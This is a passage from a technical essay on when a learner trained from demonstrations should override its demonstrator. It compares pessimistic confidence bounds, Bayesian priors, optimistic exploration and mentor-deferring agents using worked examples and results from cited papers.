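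Pessimism also solves their example with 1,000 actions. At the 5% level, Hoeffding's lower bound on the success rate is about 98% for the good action, which has 10,000 trials, and below zero for an action that succeeded in its only trial.

Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. In a small grid world and four simple video games, the plain maximizer did well when the recorded behaviour was varied and badly when it came from a near-optimal policy. The pessimistic learners matched a good demonstrator and improved somewhat on a more varied one. The exception was Freeway, one of the video games, where the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, although the plain maximizer did almost perfectly on moderately varied data. In the video games, Buckman and colleagues tested only penalties on departures from the recorded behaviour, because they knew of no sound way to compute a neural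 network's uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues proved a similar result for whole policies. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true value, $\hat V(\pi)$ its estimate, and $R(\pi)$ a margin that holds for all candidate policies at once. Their learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$. With $\pi^*$ as the best policy,

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

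The outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its margin, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best policy, however poorly the records cover the other policies. This means we don't need to assume that the records cover every action well.

The records must still cover the best policy. If the best action never occurs in them, its margin has no useful limit. If the demonstrator takes the best action with at least some fixed probability in every situation, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ as the number of records $T$ grows, even if the demonstrator adapts and gives up bad actions very quickly. But the learner must know how likely the demonstrator was to choose each recorded action. An online service can log these probabilities, but a person steering a robot arm cannot report them.

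Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, restrict departures for a more practical reason. They want a new policy's improvement to pass a significance test on records that played no part in choosing it. Their method, published in October 2025, therefore weighs the expected improvement $\Delta(\pi)$ against the expected z-score,

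$$\mathbb E[Z(\pi)]=\frac{\Delta(\pi)}{\operatorname{SE}(\pi)},$$

where $\operatorname{SE}(\pi)$ is the standard error of the estimated improvement. A policy that often takes rare actions has a large standard error, because few of the held-out records are relevant to it. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the existing one and shifts some probability toward actions with higher predicted values. Beyond that point, any further increase in the expected improvement lowers the z-score.

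Suppose a model predicts a gain of 0.5 from the alternative action in two situations, and the demonstrator takes that action 1% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. To maximise the z-score, the learner should shift about nine times as much probability in the second situation as in the first. With 1,000 held-out records from a single situation, the expected z-score is 1.4 for the first and 4.3 for the second. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so a real improvement through the rarer action would fail more often than not. The method uses the model's predictions to choose which actions to favour, so a false prediction can still make it favour the wrong one, but the separate test gives engineers a chance to notice before they adopt the policy.

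### The Bayesian objection

Worst-case guarantees matter most to someone who must avoid a bad result. An engineer who cares about average performance may do better without pessimism. Aouali and colleagues prove that if the true values come from the learner's prior, no rule does better on average than choosing the action with the highest posterior mean. An action's posterior mean is its expected true value given the records, so this choice has the highest expected value for every possible dataset, and therefore on average over all of them. The optimizer's curse also disappears, because the posterior mean of the chosen action is correct on average.

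Subtracting a margin can only lower this average, because it sometimes makes the learner take an action with a lower expected value. A good prior already makes the learner cautious about novel actions, to the extent that such actions are usually bad.

The table shows each rule's expected total gain over the demonstrator in the earlier example of 2,000 situations, half with a novel alternative and half with a familiar one.

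| Rule | Half of the alternatives are better | One in ten is better |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 317 | −83 |
| Shrinkage, prior mean −0.5 | 219 | 36 |
| Lower confidence bound | 146 | 23 |
| At least five trials | 222 | 22 |
| Highest posterior mean, correct prior | 317 | 36 |

When half of the alternatives are better than the demonstrated action, the correct prior is symmetric around that action's value, so choosing the action with the highest average is the best rule. Using the lower confidence bound instead avoids 95% of that rule's wrongful overrides but loses more than half of its gain. When only one alternative in ten is better, choosing the highest average produces a net loss, while the lower confidence bound produces a modest gain and the correct prior a larger one.

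A prior can also connect actions. In Aouali and colleagues' method, related actions share hidden characteristics, so records of one action help estimate the others, including actions nobody has tried. In experiments with simulated data and film ratings, the method did better than treating each action separately, and its advantage in the simulations grew with the number of actions. They did not compare it with a pessimistic rule, so the case against pessimism depends on the proof.

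### When the prior or the margin is wrong

Aouali and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it relies on a correct prior. The prior mean has a weight of $1-w$ in the posterior mean, so an error in it distorts the estimates of the least-tried actions most. With $\tau=0.5$, the full error carries over to an untried action, but only 80% of it remains after one trial and 29% after ten.

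Suppose an engineer expects alternatives to be better than the demonstrated action by 0.5, but they are actually worse by 0.5. With the same $\tau$, the learner wrongly overrides in 17% of datasets after ten trials, in 93% after one, and always when the alternative is untried. Using the raw averages would have been much safer. An equally large error in the other direction makes the learner miss most improvements among novel actions, but it does no worse than the demonstrator.

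Estimating the prior from the records, a method called empirical Bayes, may not solve this. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* uses this method, choosing the prior under which the recorded successes and failures of all items are most likely. This works if the items with records are typical of the rest. But a skilled demonstrator chooses promising actions over hopeless ones, so a prior fitted to the recorded actions will probably overestimate how often the others succeed.

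Margins can also fail for actions with few trials. If the learner underestimates the noise by half, the risk of a wrongful override rises from 1.6% to 9% after one trial, and from 0.06% to 0.8% after ten. A learner that estimates the noise separately for each action can make a worse mistake. If the grasp from above succeeds in both of its trials, the outcomes do not vary, so the estimated standard error is zero. The lower bound is then 100%, and the learner overrides the side grasp. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this because its margin depends only on the number of trials.

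For neural networks, engineers often measure uncertainty by how much several critics disagree. But critics trained on the same records can share an error. If every critic has learned from side grasps that more force is better, all of them may overrate a grasp at full force by a similar amount, and subtracting their disagreement would hardly lower the score. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, best-of-N selection ruined MolmoAct2's performance even with a deduction for disagreement.

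A rule that checks only the current action can also miss errors that bootstrapping carried back from a later step, as in the example of pushing a block to the edge of the table. The uncertainty penalty of Buckman and colleagues avoids this because it enters the calculation at every step. If the penalty rules out the untried scoop at the edge, the estimated value of pushing falls from 0.855 to its correct 0.45, and the learner lifts the block right away.

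## Trying the novel action or asking the demonstrator first

The rules in the previous section are meant for a learner that can't add to its records. If the learner can act and see the result, an override is also a trial of the novel action, and the result can correct the estimate that led to the override. The learner can therefore tolerate some mistakes that would be serious if its records were fixed. It may also be able to ask the demonstrator before it acts.

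### How a mistaken override ends

In the running example, the demonstrated action is worth 0, the alternative is worth −0.5, and single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The learner has one recorded trial of the alternative and overrides if that outcome was positive. When this happens, the outcome averages 0.64. The next outcome averages −0.5, because nobody selected it for being high. The expected average after one and two new trials is therefore

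$$\frac{0.64-0.5}{2}\approx 0.07,\qquad \frac{0.64-0.5-0.5}{3}\approx -0.12 .$$

The learner goes back to the demonstrated action as soon as the alternative's average drops below 0. This takes one new trial in 46% of cases and at most two in 66%. About 4% of the mistakes last longer than ten trials. On average, the mistake lasts 2.9 trials and the learner loses 1.4 in total. If its records were fixed, a learner that met the same situation a thousand times would repeat the mistake every time and lose 500.

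A neural network may need more trials than this, because training fits one new record together with thousands of old ones. Still, Wang and Wang's learner, which practises while it trains, reached 99% success on two simulated assembly tasks in less than 25 minutes, even though early errors in its scores probably misled it at times.

Feedback corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. If the alternative is instead worth +0.5, a learner that always follows the higher average eventually gives it up for good in 47% of cases, another instance of the hot stove effect. In 31% the recorded trial was already negative, and in the other 16% later bad luck pulls the average below 0.

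### Optimism with feedback, pessimism without

One remedy is to favour uncertain actions deliberately. Buckman and colleagues contrast the optimism principle, which picks the policy with the highest best-case value, with the pessimism principle, which picks the one with the highest worst-case value. The usual form of optimism is an upper confidence bound, which adds the margin that a lower confidence bound subtracts. In the example, the learner tries the alternative as long as

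$$\bar x+k\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}>0 .$$

With $k=1.645$, the learner gives up an alternative worth +0.5 in fewer than 5% of cases, but it takes longer to give up a bad one. If the average stays close to the true −0.5, the bound falls below 0 at the eleventh trial, after ten new trials in which the learner loses 5 in total. Over a thousand repetitions, an alternative worth +0.5 yields 500, so the benefit of keeping a good alternative can easily outweigh the loss from the extra trials.

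On fixed records, the same rule would choose the alternative worth −0.5 in 87% of datasets, and the learner would never discover the mistake. The lower bound made this mistake in 1.6%. The best direction for the margin depends on which errors persist. Underestimates persist with or without feedback, while overestimates persist mainly without it. Without feedback, overestimates do more harm, because underestimating an alternative leaves the learner no worse off than its demonstrator.

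Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, measured what a learner loses when it stops trying its own proposals. They tested Hu and colleagues' rule, which executes either the learner's or the expert's proposal, whichever scores higher. The expert was an existing controller. On a task with four water tanks, the expert earned 98% of what a learner without an expert achieved. The learner using the rule finished with a score of 239.4, compared with 243.1 for the learner without an expert. This small loss did not appear on a furnace task where the expert earned 80%.

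Berthelot and colleagues' own method scores both actions cautiously, then picks one at random, with the higher-scoring action more likely to be chosen, so it keeps trying both. It reached 242.7 on the tanks. They advise engineers to use the expert alone on both tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their figures, because learning without any expert did better than the expert on each.

### When a trial is worth its cost

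Optimism is worthwhile only if similar situations keep coming up. If nine novel actions in ten are worth −0.5 per use, and the learner loses 5 ruling out each one, the total loss is 45. The one good action has to make up that loss, which takes 90 uses at 0.5 each. A learner that will meet the situation only a few more times should keep following the demonstrator.

Feedback also has to be prompt. If results arrive only after a hundred further choices, the learner loses 50 to a mistaken override before it can make the first correction. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, the only reward came at the end of each stay, so it was impossible to tell from it which treatment had helped or harmed.

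The loss from a single trial must be limited, since feedback can be misleading when disasters are too rare to show up in a few trials. Suppose an alternative grasp usually gains 0.5 but breaks the gripper one time in a hundred, at a loss of 100. Its true value is about −0.5, but ten trials pass without a breakage 90% of the time, so the results will usually strengthen the learner's mistaken belief that the grasp is worthwhile.

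The effects must also be reversible. A robot can pick up a foam block it has dropped, but a doctor cannot try another treatment on a patient who has died. If a trial can remove all later choices, the learner may correct its estimate too late to act on it.

### An agent that defers to its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent for situations where trying an action could be disastrous. The agent can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human or an existing safe policy.

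The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among these models:

$$Y=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\beta}V_\nu^{\pi},$$

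where $\mathcal M_\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random according to its current probabilities, and one model of the mentor's behaviour in the same way. It calculates the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world, and defers if

$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0 .$$

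Here $Z$ is a positive random number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. In that example, if $X=0.8$ and $Y=0.4$, the agent has a 20% chance of deferring. The agent defers more often when the mentor might add more.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove a safety result. For an event $E$ that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

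$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

In this bound, $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model. The proof compares the true model with a rival that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The constant $c_E$ is the rival's initial probability divided by the true model's. Observations before $E$ can't distinguish the two models, so the rival stays in the set if $\beta$ is high enough. Any policy that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds a better policy or defers. The designers don't need to have thought of $E$, but the world-models must be rich enough to detect it.

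The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ above 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a period before the agent starts could raise the true model's probability.

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's actual behaviour are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The event also stays impossible only if the mentor never causes it. The performance results hold in the limit and give no figure for how many questions the agent asks along the way. Nobody could compute the agent's policy except with very simple sets of models.

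The drawback of this guarantee is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, however good that action is. The agent can still improve on how the mentor chooses among its usual actions. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent will in the long run take the better one more than half the time. But when the agent defers, it sees only the result of the mentor's action, so it can stop asking without ever learning what the novel action does.

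### Asking when estimates disagree

Practical systems often train several networks on the same experience and ask for help when their outputs differ too much. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) does this with critics for a simulated car crossing junctions without traffic signals. The car requests advice when its critics disagree more than they usually have in recent steps, or when the risk of its chosen action is unusually high. A rule-based controller then drives for five steps, and the car must drive without advice for the next five.

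The table shows success rates on unfamiliar junctions, where the car no longer had access to the controller.

| Share of training in which the car may ask | Success at 75% traffic density | Success at full density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

These shares are upper limits, not counts of requests. Each figure comes from three training runs, and the gains are about as large as the variation between evaluations. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the drop at 75% to overreliance on the controller. Their measure of disagreement averages over all the actions available in a situation, so it could easily miss one novel action in an otherwise familiar situation.

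In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) measured the share of the robot's steps that required help under different rules for asking.

| Who decides when to ask | Cup task, real robot | Block task, real robot | Simulated nut task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several policies | 16% | 26% | 27% |
| A person watching | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Yuan and colleagues' system | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |

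The system predicts the outcomes of ten candidate action sequences, and a vision-language model compares descriptions of those outcomes with the instruction. If several outcomes seem to fit, the robot asks a question, which counts as one step of help. It requests a physical correction only if none fits. Training on the corrections raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points in each real task, a difference of only three trials out of 20 per condition.

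The ensemble in this comparison consisted of policies, which can disagree even when every option would work, as when there are several good ways to grasp a cup. Disagreement among critics about an action's value would be more relevant to an override. But critics can agree because they share an error, as in the earlier example of gripping at full force, and then the learner doesn't ask.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show both kinds of failure in a driving simulator. The disagreement measure did not react when the car in front turned suddenly, and it requested help on a curve that the learner could already handle. They instead train a network to predict when a person would step in, and report a 40% improvement over an uncertainty-based method in human effort and learning efficiency. However, their network learns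 to ask whenever the learner's action differs greatly from the human's, so it would catch many wrongful overrides but also ask about good ones.

### Why a large apparent gain is a poor reason not to ask

A learner could save questions by asking only when the apparent gain is small, on the assumption that a large lead will survive some error. With rarely tried actions, this skips the questions that matter most. Take the earlier prior, in which alternatives have a mean value of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Given an average of $\bar x$, the expected error is

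$$(1-w)(\bar x+0.5),$$

where $w$ is the weight of the average, as before. Each extra point of apparent gain therefore contains 0.8 points of error after one trial but only 0.29 after ten.

The table also gives the value of a correct answer, which is the average improvement in one decision if the learner finds out the alternative's true value before choosing.

| Apparent gain | Expected true gain, one trial | Value of an answer, one trial | Expected true gain, ten trials | Value of an answer, ten trials |
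|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.002 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.29 | under 0.001 |

After ten trials, an apparent gain of 1 is a good reason to go ahead without asking. After one trial, the same gain means an expected loss, and an answer is worth about sixty times as much as it is after ten. With one trial, the value of asking rises until the apparent gain reaches 2, where the alternative is equally likely to be better or worse. A learner should therefore consider both the gain and the number of trials.

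### When the demonstrator does not know either

So far the demonstrator has answered correctly, but the demonstrator may never have tried the novel action. Suppose the learner has never tried a given alternative and expects to meet the situation 1,000 more times. One alternative in ten is better than the demonstrated action by 0.5, and the rest are worse by 0.5. Without further information, the learner should keep the demonstrated action, which is worth 0.

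A demonstrator who knows the truth would let the learner switch in exactly the right cases. The answer would be worth $1{,}000\times0.1\times0.5=50$.

A demonstrator who has never tried the alternative might simply say that it is worse. That answer would be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't help the learner, who would have kept the demonstrated action anyway. A more discerning demonstrator might correctly judge 90% of the good alternatives and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 alternatives, this person would recommend nine of the ten good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones. Only half of the recommendations would be right, so following them would gain nothing on average.

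Now suppose the learner runs ten trials. They cost 4 on average, since a random alternative is worth −0.4. If $S$ is the sum of the outcomes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the alternative is better by $e^{S}$. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the learner should switch if $S$ is above $\log 9$, or about 2.2. This happens for 81% of good alternatives and 1.1% of bad ones, so the expected gain over 1,000 uses is

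$$1{,}000\times0.5\times(0.1\times0.81-0.9\times0.011)\approx 35 .$$

| Source of information | Expected gain over 1,000 uses | Cost of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator who knows | 50 | none |
| Demonstrator who is right 95% of the time | 25 | none |
| Demonstrator who is right 90% of the time | 0 | none |
| Ten trials | 35 | 4 |
| One trial | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Ten trials of the novel action are worth more than the opinion of a demonstrator who is right 95% of the time, even if asking is free. The benefit of those trials makes up for the losses from running them once the situation will recur about 113 times. A single trial is nearly worthless because its result is rarely strong enough to change the decision.

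People also give imperfect advice about tasks they can do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight participants correcting simulated robots over 24 training runs. The corrections scored lower than demonstrations by similar people, and generally no higher than the trained policy's actions in the same situations. The scores came from learned critics, which may score unusual human actions inaccurately, so part of that gap could be error.

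Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion to test. They add a bonus to the critic's score for it, which encourages the learner to try similar actions, and the bonus matters less as corrections become rarer. A second critic, trained without the bonus, supplies the bootstrapped values so that the bonus doesn't spread backward and make the mistakes that led to the correction look attractive. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

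Testing is worthwhile only if a bad trial loses no more than about 0.5. Engineers can often keep the loss small by running the robot slowly, using a foam block, and having a person ready to stop it. If they can't, and the demonstrator knows nothing about the novel action, the learner should keep to the demonstrated one.
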